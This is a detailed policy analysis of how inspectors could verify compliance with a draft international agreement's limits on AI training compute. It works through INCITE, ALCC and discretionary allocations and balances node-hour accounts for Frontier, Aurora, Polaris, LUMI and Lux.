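Applicants write the public description of their own project. INCITE (2026) asks them for a short paragraph for possible public use, which becomes the first draft of the fact sheet if they win. They write this paragraph before the award, and some fact sheets don't match the award that followed. The sheet for a Princeton fusion project describes computing on Frontier and Aurora, although the award is for Aurora and Polaris. For a drug discovery project, the original announcement credits Anouar Benali of Qubit Pharmaceuticals with the 1,300,000 node-hours, while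 the fact sheet names Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University as principal investigator and doesn't list Benali at all. INCITE lets projects change their leader on request, which may fully explain the difference. Still, an operator who compiled a declaration from these pages would copy their errors into it, and inspectors would spend time on those errors instead of on something suspicious. The operator should work from the current award file and date every entry.

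### Declared science that trains large models

So far the entry mostly describes a project's purpose, but the draft agreement restricts a kind of computation, regardless of its purpose. One 2026 project at Purdue University will simulate airflow over a hypersonic Army reference vehicle. An AI agreement would not restrict this work as long as the team trains no large models. Another project, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, plans to train a 100-billion-parameter language model on veterans' health records, partly to identify patients at risk of suicide. By the six-operation rule, that model would need the inspectors' approval after about 17 billion tokens and would pass 10²⁴ FLOP at 1.7 trillion.

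AuroraGPT is the clearest example. Rick Stevens of Argonne leads the project, which builds general-purpose language models for science. INCITE (2025) gave it 770,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2025, and the 2026 renewal is for 3,000,000, almost four times as many. According to the project's fact sheet, the team will train models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters on general text, computer code and scientific data. It will then refine them with instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good answers) and reinforcement learning (training on scores given to the model's outputs).

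If the team spent the whole Aurora award on training at 35% of peak, it would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit and equal to the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The actual total should be lower, because some of the time will go to evaluation, data preparation and failed runs, and it will be divided among several models.

The project's title doesn't show whether its training runs would stay under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the proposed models vary so much in size. The team described the whole range to its reviewers in one proposal, and one award covers it. An 8-billion-parameter model could train on about 21 trillion tokens before reaching the limit, far more than the 20 tokens per parameter that a common rule of thumb suggests for efficient training. A 400-billion-parameter model would reach the limit after about 420 billion tokens, or roughly one per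 parameter, so any serious attempt to train it would exceed the limit.

In Baker and colleagues' terms, AuroraGPT's declaration could be accurate and the project could still be non-compliant. The team is breaking no rule today because no agreement is in force. Under an agreement, it would have to shrink its largest model or apply for an exception.

A verifier also can't simply separate the AI projects from the rest. An MIT group's calculations of metal alloys depend on machine-learned models of the forces between atoms. A Harvard group will train similar models for batteries and catalysts, and the Princeton fusion team uses a trained network to replace part of a plasma simulation. These networks are probably tiny compared with a language model. The AI project "Ab Initio Foundation Models for Riboswitch Inhibitors" will also run quantum simulations on Aurora to produce training data for its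 model. The fact sheet doesn't break down the project's node-hours between the simulations and the AI work.

In its guidance on the current call, INCITE encourages applicants to indicate on the submission site whether their work has a substantial AI component. This question is a useful start, but it has no numerical threshold, and "substantial" could mean important to the science or large in node-hours. "Yes" would be a reasonable answer for both the alloy project and AuroraGPT.

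### Questions to add to the application

Five more answers would let a verifier apply the draft agreement's limits to an award. The last column shows how much of this information AuroraGPT's fact sheet already provides.

| Question | Why the verifier needs it | AuroraGPT's public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training FLOP, for each model and in total | To compare with the limits of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ | None |
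| Parameters in the largest model | To check the FLOP figure | 400 billion or more |
| Starting weights, with the exact version | To decide whether the lower limit for existing models applies | None named; the summary suggests training from scratch |
| Type and amount of training data | To check the FLOP figure and judge requests for exceptions | General text, code and scientific data; no amounts |
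| Release plan for the trained weights | To know who will hold the model, and whether outsiders can examine it | None |

The form needs careful instructions for calculating the FLOP figure. For a standard language model, the applicant can use the six-operation rule. Some newer models activate only part of the network for each token, so applicants using them should report both total and active parameters and use the active ones in the calculation. For other kinds of network, it may be easier to multiply the planned training node-hours by the measured speed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a lot of text for every update to its weights. The form would have to specify whether to count the computation used to generate that text, or two teams with identical plans could report very different totals.

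The type of data a project uses can affect whether it qualifies for an exception. The veterans' health project might qualify as medical technology, but inspectors from another country could hardly expect to read the records, so they may get only a description of the data and a token count. A release plan also helps, because if a team publishes its weights, anyone can count the parameters and test what the model can do. But a plan to publish isn't automatically reassuring, since it also gives others a new starting point for further training.

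Most applicants should have very little extra to do. They already calculate node-hours for each milestone, which is enough for a first screening question. Even at 65% of peak, 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 node-hours on Frontier or 1,600 on Aurora. A team that trains nothing, or whose training will use less than that in total, could tick a box and stop. For the others, the five answers would take perhaps half a page in an application that already includes a 15-page narrative.

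The box leaves a loophole because ten small projects could each train the same model a little further and pass the weights along, without any of them reaching 10²² FLOP on its own. Every team that continues training a model from another project should therefore answer the question on starting weights, however small its own share of the training.

Timing is a bigger problem than length. INCITE's deadline for 2027 awards was June 15, 2026, and the projects can run until the end of December 2027. An AI team would have to name its starting weights up to eighteen months before using them, possibly before the best open model for the job exists. Holding teams strictly to their original answers would push them toward outdated models or vague descriptions. It would be better to treat the proposal's answers as estimates and require exact ones shortly before any run above 10²² FLOP, when the draft agreement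 would require the team to submit its code and data anyway.

The new answers would also be weaker evidence than the old ones, because everyone would know what the training questions were for. INCITE looks for projects that use at least 20% of a machine, or about 2,100 nodes on Aurora. A training run of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days. An AI team therefore has a reason to make its run sound ambitious to the review panel and modest to the verifier.

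The verifier should compare the declaration with the proposal. Suppose a team with 3,000,000 node-hours on Aurora declared that its only training run was for an 8-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. That run would take about 28,000 node-hours at 35% of peak, less than 1% of the award. The verifier would then check whether the proposal's milestone table accounts for the other 99%, since the team had written the proposal to persuade reviewers that it needed the full award.

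## Machine time that outside reviewers never see

A verifier can compare a declaration with a proposal only if someone wrote a proposal and outsiders reviewed it. A machine's coverage is the share of its usable node-hours that were allocated through such proposals. On Frontier in 2024, coverage was a little under three-quarters, and the remaining node-hours were enough for dozens of training runs above the draft agreement's limit.

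### Frontier and Aurora

Oak Ridge and Argonne both allocate 60% of the time on their largest machines to INCITE, 30% to ALCC and 10% to discretionary awards. *Two Decades of Leadership* (Shankar, 2025) gives these figures for Oak Ridge, and *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) gives them for Argonne. The Department of Energy's *Call for Proposals* sets ALCC's share at 10% to 30% of each machine, so 30% is the maximum. Review is less independent for the programs with smaller shares. Outside panels review INCITE proposals, while discretionary awards need approval only from the facility's own management.

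*High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public figures for actual use. Excluding outages, Frontier had 83.6 million node-hours available in 2024. (A full year on 9,408 nodes would give only 82 million, but Oak Ridge had apparently added nodes, since it ran a benchmark on 9,604 that year.) Jobs used 72.5 million of the available node-hours. INCITE projects used 43.4 million, ALCC projects 18.8 million and discretionary projects 6.8 million, which leaves 3.5 million outside all three programs. Staff and vendor projects probably used much of that.

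More than 3.5 million node-hours may have fallen outside the programs. The INCITE figure seems to include January 2025, because Oak Ridge gives expiring projects a thirteenth month, while the 72.5 million total covers only calendar 2024. Abraham and colleagues also list each program's percentage of delivered time, and those percentages imply that INCITE used about 41.3 million node-hours and that 5.6 million fell outside the programs. Even 3.5 million node-hours, at 35% of peak performance, could supply almost 7×10²⁴ FLOP of training.

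Discretionary awards on Frontier averaged about 28,800 node-hours in 2024, almost exactly what a very efficient team would need to exceed the draft's 10²³ limit on further training of existing models. The largest awards, at 500,000 node-hours or more, exceed the tolerance of about 280,000 for a new model. At Argonne, the discretionary category includes early-science work and proprietary projects.

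A verifier shouldn't rely on the nominal 10% either. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports that discretionary projects used 966,200 node-hours on Polaris in 2024, about 23% of the three programs' combined use.

Coverage also overstates how much time the reviewers approved. INCITE's 2024 projects used 12% more Frontier time than their combined awards, an extra 4.6 million node-hours. Oak Ridge encouraged this so that the program would get all of its hours within the year. From October, it waived the usual penalties for projects that had used up their allocation, until they reached 125% of it. Under ALCC's current call, the program takes back a percentage of unused hours on November 1, 2026 and March 1, 2027 and gives them to other projects. In both cases reviewers approved the project but not the additional hours, so a declaration should list those hours separately.

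The ALCC call, which offers 16 million node-hours on Aurora, allows a rough estimate for that machine. If those hours are the program's full 30% share, Argonne expects to allocate about 53 million in total, while Aurora's 10,624 nodes could supply 93 million in a year. Outages, idle nodes and a safety margin must account for some of the 40 million difference, but the same calculation for Frontier gives 67 million out of 82 million, a much smaller gap. If 16 million is less than 30%, Aurora's gap is smaller than 40 million. Argonne could settle the question by publishing Aurora's use by program, as Oak Ridge does for Frontier.

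### LUMI's European and national shares

European machines have a second owner whose time must also be counted. LUMI, in Finland, belongs partly to a consortium of eleven countries, each with its own share of the time (Maj and Ciżnicki, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking resources for Polish researchers*, 2025). LUMI's accelerator nodes could supply about 26 million node-hours a year. The Joint Undertaking's 35–50% would be 9 to 13 million, leaving 13 to 17 million for the consortium. If the countries divided that equally, each would have at least 1.2 million, more than four times the tolerance. In practice, the shares probably depend on what each country paid.

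National rules can be strict. Poland awards its share through two competitive calls a year, open only to researchers at Polish institutions, and judges applications on scientific merit, technical feasibility and the team's experience. The first eight rounds produced 47 grants. Poland also awards one-month test grants all year, which are easier to get. But the Polish reviewers answer to Polish institutions, so a verifier investigating Poland would give their judgment less weight than a European panel's. A verifier would also have to learn the rules of eleven countries to judge one machine.

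The European calls vary widely in strictness. Development access is for improving codes before a larger application. EuroHPC JU (2025) evaluates these requests monthly and promises access within two to three weeks. Each award is a small number of node-hours over one year. Benchmark access lasts up to three months and typically provides no more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The center that hosts the machine checks whether the work is technically feasible.

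The fastest routes are for companies doing AI. They belong to the AI Factories, a European initiative that combines supercomputer time with expert support:

| Access for industrial AI | Size | Longest duration | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Entry-level tests | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 year, extendable by 3 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

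Four working days is too little time to convene a scientific panel. On LUMI, if a GPU-hour means one hour on a whole accelerator, a full Fast Lane award is 12,500 node-hours, enough for between 2×10²² and 5×10²² FLOP. That exceeds the threshold above which the draft agreement would require inspectors' approval. Three to five such awards, used one after another on the same model, would reach the 10²³ limit. Large Scale awards are a bigger concern because they have no maximum size, although applicants must first have held a Playground or Benchmark award.

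### Time outside any program

A new machine runs for some time before its first reviewed project starts. The vendor and the laboratory run acceptance tests to show that it meets the contract, and early-science teams then try out their codes. Collins (2025), in *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*, describes these teams as running real codes on real science problems. Nineteen early-science projects and 15 from the Exascale Computing Project, the department's effort to prepare software for exascale machines, were ready to use Aurora. Argonne opened the machine to researchers in January 2025, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's First Year*. Frontier first passed an exaFLOP per second in 2022, but Oak Ridge counts 2023 as its first production year. Neither laboratory has an obvious reason to hide what its machine did before production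 began, but one month on all of Aurora's nodes is 7.8 million node-hours, about fifty times the machine's tolerance of 160,000.

Maintenance is much better documented. Frontier was unavailable to users for about 133 hours in 2024, or 1.3 million node-hours. Calculated from the availability and interruption figures that Abraham and colleagues report, this downtime consisted of nine scheduled outages averaging 13 hours each and three unscheduled ones totaling about 16 hours. Oak Ridge has to announce regular maintenance at least 72 hours ahead and emergency fixes at least 24 hours ahead, so hundreds of users should have emails with the dates. The availability target allows much more downtime than Frontier had. In the first year after acceptance, a machine can be down 20% of the time and still meet the target, which on Frontier would be more than 16 million node-hours.

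Benchmarks can take up the whole machine. In 2024 an Oak Ridge team working with AMD, which makes Frontier's chips, ran a standard test of 64-bit arithmetic on 9,604 nodes and improved the machine's result by 12%. At that size, 29 hours of testing and tuning would use about 280,000 node-hours. Some benchmarks also train AI models. The facility wrote one called FORGE for the procurement of Frontier's successor. Bidders train a language model on 257 billion tokens of scientific text, and by the six-operation rule, training one with more than about 6.5 billion parameters would take over 10²² FLOP. A declaration therefore needs to explain any machine time it labels "benchmark".

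Operators also reserve nodes for a single team, such as before a deadline or during an experiment. No one else can use reserved nodes, even when no job is running, so a verifier needs the dates and sizes of reservations as well as the job records. Urgent government requests can go through ALCC or through discretionary awards, which Martin describes as partly for "immediate needs". The program totals may already include those hours, so the operator should avoid counting them twice.

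Argonne now runs language models on its own systems and lets researchers send them requests, a newer kind of use that fits none of these categories. In *Director's Letter*, Papka argues that batch jobs alone no longer suit many kinds of research. Many projects can share one running model, so its node-hours may not be tied to any single proposal. The nodes running these finished models could equally be used for training.

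### Machines shared with companies

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced partnerships in which companies help pay for government supercomputers and get part of the computing time. Department of Energy (2025) describes two machines with AMD at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery, the second of which is due in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, citing Reuters, reports that the companies pay for hardware and software, the laboratory hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing power.

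Lux is already running. The department had planned to deploy it in early 2026, and AMD expected funded projects to start in October. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion*, reported on November 20 that it was live. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility says Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year. Half of this goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal initiative to speed up science with AI. The other half is for paid use by companies and public bodies, and AMD will use some of it for its own development and testing. Paying projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. In its description of Lux, the facility mentions an application process for buyers but no scientific panel, and names no customer except AMD.

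For AI training, Lux is roughly as powerful as the whole of Frontier, and none of its time goes through INCITE or ALCC. Its total of 3.5 million node-hours is far below Frontier's 83.6 million, but each Lux node has eight much newer accelerators, each with an 8-bit peak of 5 petaFLOP per second. At 65% of that peak, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 11,000 node-hours. The smallest purchase Oak Ridge accepts is 175,000 node-hours over six months, or 16 times as much.

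Argonne's planned machines would be far larger. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* lists 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. Equinox was due in 2026, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both as still in the planning stages. If each Solstice chip matches a B300's 2,250 teraFLOP per second and runs at 35% of that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take three and a half hours and one of 10²⁶ about two weeks.

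DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that Solstice's funding model includes "industry investments and use cases". The partners have not published how its time is split between government and industry. Scientists are supposed to use the two machines to train new frontier models for open science, so much of the declared work would need an exception from the draft agreement. Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to other Nvidia hardware, and a declaration limited to machines at the laboratories could miss time used on that hardware.

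Some government machines have no open program. The main American examples belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its El Capitan is one of the world's most powerful computers, and MEA Tech Watch lists El Dorado at Sandia National Laboratories as another system for the weapons mission. Tuolumne, a companion to El Capitan, is for open science. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two more machines planned at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. A verifier would have to find out how much of either will be open to outside scientists. If a machine has no open time, allocation records won't help and the verifier will need other methods.

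Oak Ridge's separate test and development system for Frontier is itself one of the world's 100 fastest computers, so it needs its own entry in the declaration.

### The size of the gaps

The table compares each block of time with the machine's tolerance for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. That tolerance is 280,000 node-hours on Frontier and LUMI, 160,000 on Aurora, 340,000 on Polaris and 11,000 on Lux. The Aurora rows assume that ALCC's 16 million node-hours are the full 30%.

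| Machine | Block of time | Outside review | Node-hours | Multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, 2024 | INCITE and ALCC | Yes | 60–62 million | Covered |
| | Discretionary | No | 6.8 million | 24 |
| | Staff, vendors and other use | No | 3.5–5.6 million | 13–20 |
| | Available but unused | None needed if truly idle | 11.2 million | 40 |
| | Outages | No | 1.3 million | 5 |
| Aurora, 2026–27 (estimate) | INCITE and ALCC | Yes | 48 million | Covered |
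| | Discretionary | No | 5.3 million | 33 |
| | Not allocated | No | 40 million | 250 |
| Polaris, 2024 | Discretionary | No | 0.97 million | 3 |
| LUMI, one year | European calls | Strict to very light | 9–13 million | Partly covered |
| | Consortium countries | National | 13–17 million | 47–61 |
| Lux, one year | Genesis Mission | No panel described | 1.75 million | 160 |
| | Paid use | No | 1.75 million | 160 |

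Every gap is larger than the tolerance. Reviewed proposals alone could rule out a prohibited run on Frontier only if their coverage rose from 72–74% to more than 99.6%. Someone therefore has to account for the uncovered time in another way. A gap many times the tolerance is not evidence of cheating, and most of the uncovered time on Frontier was probably idle or went to ordinary discretionary projects.

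### Review everything, or register the rest

Governments could extend peer review to all users' time, but reviewing small awards would take a lot of work. Frontier's discretionary time in 2024 amounts to about 235 awards of average size, compared with roughly 130 projects a year in INCITE and ALCC combined. If each proposal had five readers, as in INCITE, the facility would need almost 1,200 readings a year, many of them for teams that only want to find out whether their code works.

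Even a quick, lighter review can take two months, which is too slow for an emergency and would defeat the purpose of a two-day Playground award. When Oak Ridge decided to keep its older machine Summit for an extra year, it created a one-off program called SummitPLUS. Applications closed on October 30, 2023, computing experts reviewed 169 proposals, and 108 teams heard in December that they had won time. Acceptance tests and repairs contain no scientific question for a panel to judge. Companies that pay for time on Lux would also be reluctant to show their plans to reviewers who might work with competitors.

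The easier option is to require a registered purpose and budget for everything else. Before each block of time began, the operator would register the person responsible, the purpose, the software, the nodes and dates, a maximum number of node-hours, and any planned training. Oak Ridge already tracks use by job, project, program and user, and it publishes a list of its discretionary projects, so most of the work would be adding staff, vendor and maintenance time. But the operator would write the whole entry, and no outsider would have judged whether it was plausible. Registration is still useful because it gives inspectors a specific statement to test, but an untested entry shouldn't count as coverage.

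It seems best to register all awards and require outside review only above a certain size. On Frontier the cutoff could be 28,000 node-hours, the smallest amount that could exceed the 10²³ limit. Because a few awards are very large, most are probably below the average of 28,800, and the panels would not have to review most of those. The cutoff would have to apply to a team's combined awards, and to all work on the same model, or users could avoid review by splitting their requests. The small awards would still add up to more than the tolerance, so inspectors would need to check a random sample.

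The opposite approach suits Lux because it has few customers and all of them are large. Its paid half has room for only five customers at a time if each buys the minimum, and fewer once AMD takes its own hours. Inspectors could question every customer and examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, and Oak Ridge could make that a condition of sale.

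## Balancing the account of node-hours

Once the operator has registered a purpose for every block of time, a verifier can check whether the hours add up. A machine with a known number of nodes can supply only so many node-hours in a year, and the operator's records should account for them. If the number of missing node-hours exceeds the tolerance, something large may have run without a record. Published figures are detailed enough to try this check on Polaris and Frontier. For Polaris, the obvious calculation mixes figures with different definitions, which makes about 430,000 node-hours appear to be missing.

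### How a job becomes a charge

The charge for a job is the number of nodes multiplied by the time between the start and end in its job record. A team that requests 2,000 nodes for six hours but finishes in four is charged 8,000 node-hours.

Centers commonly refund hours when a hardware failure kills a job, even though the job occupied the nodes for those hours. If the operator reported only net charges, the account would omit the refunded hours, and the operator could hide other computing by labeling it as a failed job and refunding it. Some centers also charge extra for high priority, so a charge can exceed the hours used. The balance should therefore be calculated from job records, with refunds and surcharges on separate lines.

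If a job runs at Argonne when its project has no allocation left to charge, the hours go to an account called ALCFNULLPROJECT. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2024 Operational Assessment Report* lists this account among the discretionary projects on Polaris, with 264 node-hours and an "unknown" principal investigator. Those hours are less than a thousandth of the tolerance on Polaris. A verifier should want every facility to have such an account, because otherwise the facility would have to leave these hours out or add them to somebody's project.

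### Overuse and returned hours

A project can sometimes keep running jobs after its account is empty. At Argonne, an INCITE or ALCC project that uses up its allocation in the first eleven months can keep running large jobs at normal priority until it reaches 125% of that allocation. On Polaris, a large job was one that used at least 99 nodes. Smaller jobs go to a backfill queue and run on nodes that other jobs leave idle. A team that wants more hours writes a short description of its goals, and the facility's committees and managers decide whether to grant them. In 2024 Argonne gave some INCITE projects 900,000 node-hours on Polaris beyond the program's 2.5 million, partly so that INCITE would reach its target for the year.

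Facilities also take hours back from projects that fall behind. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *OLCF Policy Guides* set out the rules for INCITE:

| Date | Share of allocation used so far | Most the project can lose |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | Less than 10% | 30% of its remaining hours |
| | 10% to 15% | 15% |
| September 1 | Less than 10% | 75% |
| | 10% to 33% | 50% |
| | 33% to 50% | 33% |

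In the policy's example, a project with 1,000,000 hours has used only 50,000 by May 1, so it loses 30% of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000. The policy is old and counts core-hours, but the percentages work for any unit. On Frontier, 285,000 node-hours is about the whole tolerance. A verifier with an outdated award list could see another project overspend by that much without knowing why. Each transfer therefore needs a dated entry that names both projects and the person who approved it.

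Argonne reviews INCITE projects in the same two months, and in 2024 it reviewed ALCC projects once, after the seventh month of their year. Four of the 12 ALCC projects on Polaris in 2023–24 used less than 6% of their time. Halfway through the following year, ten projects had used 101,200 of their 1,085,900 node-hours. Argonne attributes the low use to competing computers, codes that weren't ready and changed priorities. In one case the extra time arrived after the principal investigator had moved on. ALCC took hours back from some of the larger projects, but Argonne's reported allocations don't include these reductions.

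Awards are therefore a poor guide to how a machine was used. Argonne's 2024 awards on Polaris came to 6.66 million node-hours, 35% more than the machine could have supplied if every node had run all year. Discretionary projects received 2.86 million of those hours and used 0.97 million. A verifier who added up the awards could explain every hour on Polaris and have 1.7 million node-hours left over, so the account has to use the hours that jobs actually consumed.

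### The balance and a test on Summit

The full balance is

installed node-hours = outages + idle time + system work + hours charged to projects + unexplained balance

Installed node-hours are the number of nodes multiplied by the hours in the period (8,784 for the leap year 2024). System work is what staff and vendors run to test and maintain the machine. Operators seldom publish all of these lines of the account, but they publish two percentages. Overall availability is the share of the period when users could reach the machine. Utilization is the share of the available node-hours on which jobs ran. Multiplying installed node-hours by both percentages should give the node-hours used.

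Oak Ridge's Summit is a good test because its node count stayed at 4,608 throughout its last year. It ran for 297 days, from January 24 to November 15, 2024, with an overall availability of 98.53%. These figures imply 32,362,990 available node-hours, and Abraham and colleagues report 32,363,750. The difference of 760 is due to rounding. Published figures can therefore reproduce this part of the account very closely when the node count is right and the definitions match.

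### Polaris in 2024

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility reports 2,555,700 node-hours for INCITE in the abstract of its assessment. ALCC used 601,600 and discretionary projects used 966,200, for a total of 4,123,500. Polaris has 560 nodes, enough for 4,919,040 node-hours in 2024. At 97.7% availability and 94.7% utilization, jobs should have used about 4,551,000 node-hours. About 428,000 of these are not listed under any of the three categories, which exceeds the tolerance of 340,000. At 35% of peak performance, those hours could supply about 7×10²³ FLOP of training, and at 65%, more than 10²⁴.

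The full assessment explains most of the difference. Argonne calculates utilization on only 504 of the nodes. It bought the other 56 for on-demand work, such as processing data from a scientific instrument during an experiment. Excluding those 56 lowers the implied use by 455,000 node-hours, which is more than the gap, so the implied figure is now too low.

A daily cap on utilization probably explains the overshoot. If jobs use more than 504 nodes' worth of time in a day, Argonne counts that day as 100% utilized but still includes the surplus in the total node-hours delivered. About 75 days with all 560 nodes busy would produce the 100,000 surplus node-hours needed to explain the overshoot.

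The last correction converts the total from project year to calendar year. The 2,555,700 node-hours were used by INCITE's 2024 projects, some of which ran into January 2025. During calendar 2024, INCITE jobs used 2,628,700 node-hours, including work by 2023 projects in their final month.

| Step | Node-hours |
|---|---|
| Use implied by 560 nodes and the two percentages | 4,551,000 |
| Remove the 56 on-demand nodes | −455,000 |
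| Restore use above the daily cap (inferred) | +100,000 |
| Use that Argonne reports for calendar 2024 | 4,197,000 |
| Swap INCITE's calendar-year figure for its project-year figure | −73,000 |
| Sum of the three program figures | 4,124,000 |

The missing 428,000 node-hours are therefore not evidence of hidden computing. On the 504 nodes that Argonne counts, utilization of 94.7% leaves about 229,000 node-hours idle, which is well within the tolerance. But on all 560 nodes, jobs used only 87% of the available time. The other 609,000 node-hours, nearly twice the tolerance, were either idle or unexplained. Argonne reasonably leaves the on-demand nodes out of its performance measure, since they are supposed to wait for work. A verifier has to include them, because they can train a model whether or not they count toward utilization.

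The same method works less well for 2023. Availability was 93.8% and utilization 81.1%, which on 504 nodes implies 3.36 million node-hours of use, but Argonne reports 3.68 million. The daily cap could explain the extra 322,000 only if all 560 nodes were busy on at least 240 days, which is possible but seems unlikely in a year when jobs used about 80% of the whole machine's available time. Using 560 nodes in the calculation instead gives 3.73 million, which is 51,000 too high. Perhaps Argonne changed its method between the two years. A surplus of recorded work isn't a sign of cheating, but a discrepancy of 322,000 is almost as large as the entire tolerance, and only the daily job records could resolve it.

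### Frontier in 2024

The latest assessment in the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Center Reports* is for 2024. Frontier had 83.6 million available node-hours that year and an overall availability of 98.49%, which implies 84.9 million installed node-hours, or an average of 9,664 nodes over the year.

The figure of 9,664 nodes matches none of the usual counts for Frontier. The common figure is 9,408, while Abraham and colleagues list 9,856 nodes in 77 cabinets of 128. But 9,664 is exactly halfway between the node counts of 74 and 77 full cabinets, so three new cabinets entering service around the start of July would explain it. The assessment's table of production dates has separate lines for the cabinets that Oak Ridge added to Summit in 2020 and 2021, but only one line for Frontier, dated April 2023. If the three cabinets were running from January, the operator's figures omit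 1.7 million node-hours, six times the tolerance. A commissioning record would show when the cabinets entered service.

INCITE's hours need the same calendar correction as on Polaris, which lowers them from 43.4 million to about 41.3 million. Its 2024 projects had used 105.3% of their combined awards by December 31 and 112% a month later, so they used about 2.6 million hours in January 2025. (The assessment dates the first percentage to 2023, apparently by mistake.) The correction also adds back some hours for 2023 projects that were finishing in January 2024. It raises the remainder for jobs outside the three programs from 3.5 million to 5.6 million.

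| Line of the account | Polaris, 2024 (million node-hours) | Frontier, 2024 (million node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 4.92 | 84.9 |
| Outages | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| INCITE | 2.63 | 41.3 |
| ALCC | 0.60 | 18.8 |
| Discretionary | 0.97 | 6.8 |
| System work and other use | Within discretionary | 5.6 |
| Idle or unexplained | 0.61 | 11.2 |
| Last line as a multiple of tolerance | 1.8 | 40 |

The two laboratories account for system work differently. Argonne charges all internal use to the discretionary pool, including 36,574 node-hours it allocated for the vendor's installation work. Oak Ridge leaves staff and vendor projects out of the program totals, so it would have to use its job records to itemize the 5.6 million node-hours for an inspector.

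Even when the total balances, individual projects can also show usage far above their listed awards. In the list of discretionary projects, an Oak Ridge team developing an AI foundation model for weather and climate has a most recent award of 20,000 node-hours and usage of 1,900,161. A chemistry project from the University of Melbourne also had a most recent award of 20,000 and used 806,701. Most likely, the list shows only the latest of several awards, while the usage figure covers them all. A verifier would need the full history of awards to confirm this. The check would be worth doing for the weather model, because 1.9 million node-hours spent entirely on training at 35% of peak would supply about 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the draft agreement's limit for new models.

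### Why idle time needs its own measurement

Both accounts end with a line for time that was "idle or unexplained" because the published figures can't separate the two. The public idle figure is the hours available minus the hours used, so the account always balances. If someone ran a large job and deleted its record, its hours would be counted as idle.

Nodes on a large machine can be idle for good reasons. To start a job on 5,000 nodes, the scheduler must keep nodes empty as smaller jobs finish, until enough are free. This must happen often on Frontier, where jobs that took at least a fifth of the machine used 57.55% of the node-hours in 2024. Broken nodes may also cause some of the idle time. The assessments define an interruption as an outage of the full system, so a single node waiting for repair may still count as available.

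Schedulers can record each node's state, such as running a job, out of service or free. Adding up the free periods gives a measure of idleness that doesn't depend on subtraction. Suppose those records showed 10.8 million idle node-hours on Frontier and 0.1 million for nodes under repair. Subtraction gives 11.2 million, which would leave 0.3 million unexplained, slightly above the tolerance. The operator controls these records too, so a verifier would still want independent power readings. But to falsify the account, the operator would now have to alter two sets of records consistently.

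Outages have a similar weakness, because neither laboratory counts jobs run during an outage in its utilization figures. Engineers may well need to run test jobs while users are locked out, so the operator should list what ran in each outage, with the nodes and times.

### Mistakes larger than the tolerance

A verifier working from annual reports could easily make an error bigger than a prohibited training run.

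| Mistake | Machine | Node-hours | Multiple of tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the original 9,408 nodes for 2024 | Frontier | 2.2 million | 8 |
| Adding INCITE's project-year figure to calendar-year figures | Frontier | 2.1 million | 7.5 |
| Assuming that all 9,856 nodes ran all year | Frontier | 1.7 million | 6 |
| Applying 94.7% utilization to all 560 nodes | Polaris | 455,000 | 1.3 |
| Forgetting that 2024 was a leap year | Frontier | 232,000 | 0.8 |

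Some of these errors cause false alarms, which waste time and goodwill but can be cleared up. Counting too few nodes is more dangerous because it leaves real capacity out of the account. An account for Frontier based on 9,408 nodes could balance perfectly while omitting the equivalent of 256 nodes running all year. The verifier should count the nodes in person and keep a list of serial numbers with the dates each node entered and left service.

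The correct node count also depends on its purpose. Argonne counts 560 nodes for Polaris as a whole, 504 for utilization, and 496 for deciding which jobs count as large. The last figure excludes eight of the 504 nodes because they are for debugging.

The reports also contain plain mistakes. For Summit, Abraham and colleagues list 21.4 million node-hours for the SummitPLUS program and 0.2 million for ALCC, but give a total of 29.9 million. That is 8.4 million more than the sum of the two entries, and 6.2 million more than all the jobs on Summit used that year. The total is probably left over from an earlier draft or another year. These reports were not designed to catch a government cheating on a treaty, and an annual summary published the following April comes too late to stop a training run. The verifier should ask for the underlying job records every month and use the annual reports only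 as a rough check.

### Compute accounting and the operations performed

In the compute accounting that Baker and colleagues propose, an hour counts as explained only when the verifier has confirmed the work done in it. An allocation account has a much lower standard, because any hour with a project's name on it counts. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to apply the stricter standard:

| Approach | What the verifier measures | How much declared work explains |
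|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours when chips were active | Declared operations, divided by peak speed times a high estimate of the achieved fraction |
| Estimate operations | Power drawn, converted to operations | Declared operations, plus a small allowance for arithmetic that the program repeats |
| Match physical patterns | Hours when chips were active | Hours whose power use or data traffic fits a verified job |

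Suppose a team on Frontier declares a training run of 10²³ FLOP, and the job records show that the run used 100,000 node-hours. At 65% of peak, it would need only 28,000. Under the first approach, the verifier would accept 28,000 node-hours as explained and ask about the other 72,000, which would be enough for an efficient team to do another 2.6×10²³ FLOP. Using the allocation account, the verifier would accept all 100,000 immediately.

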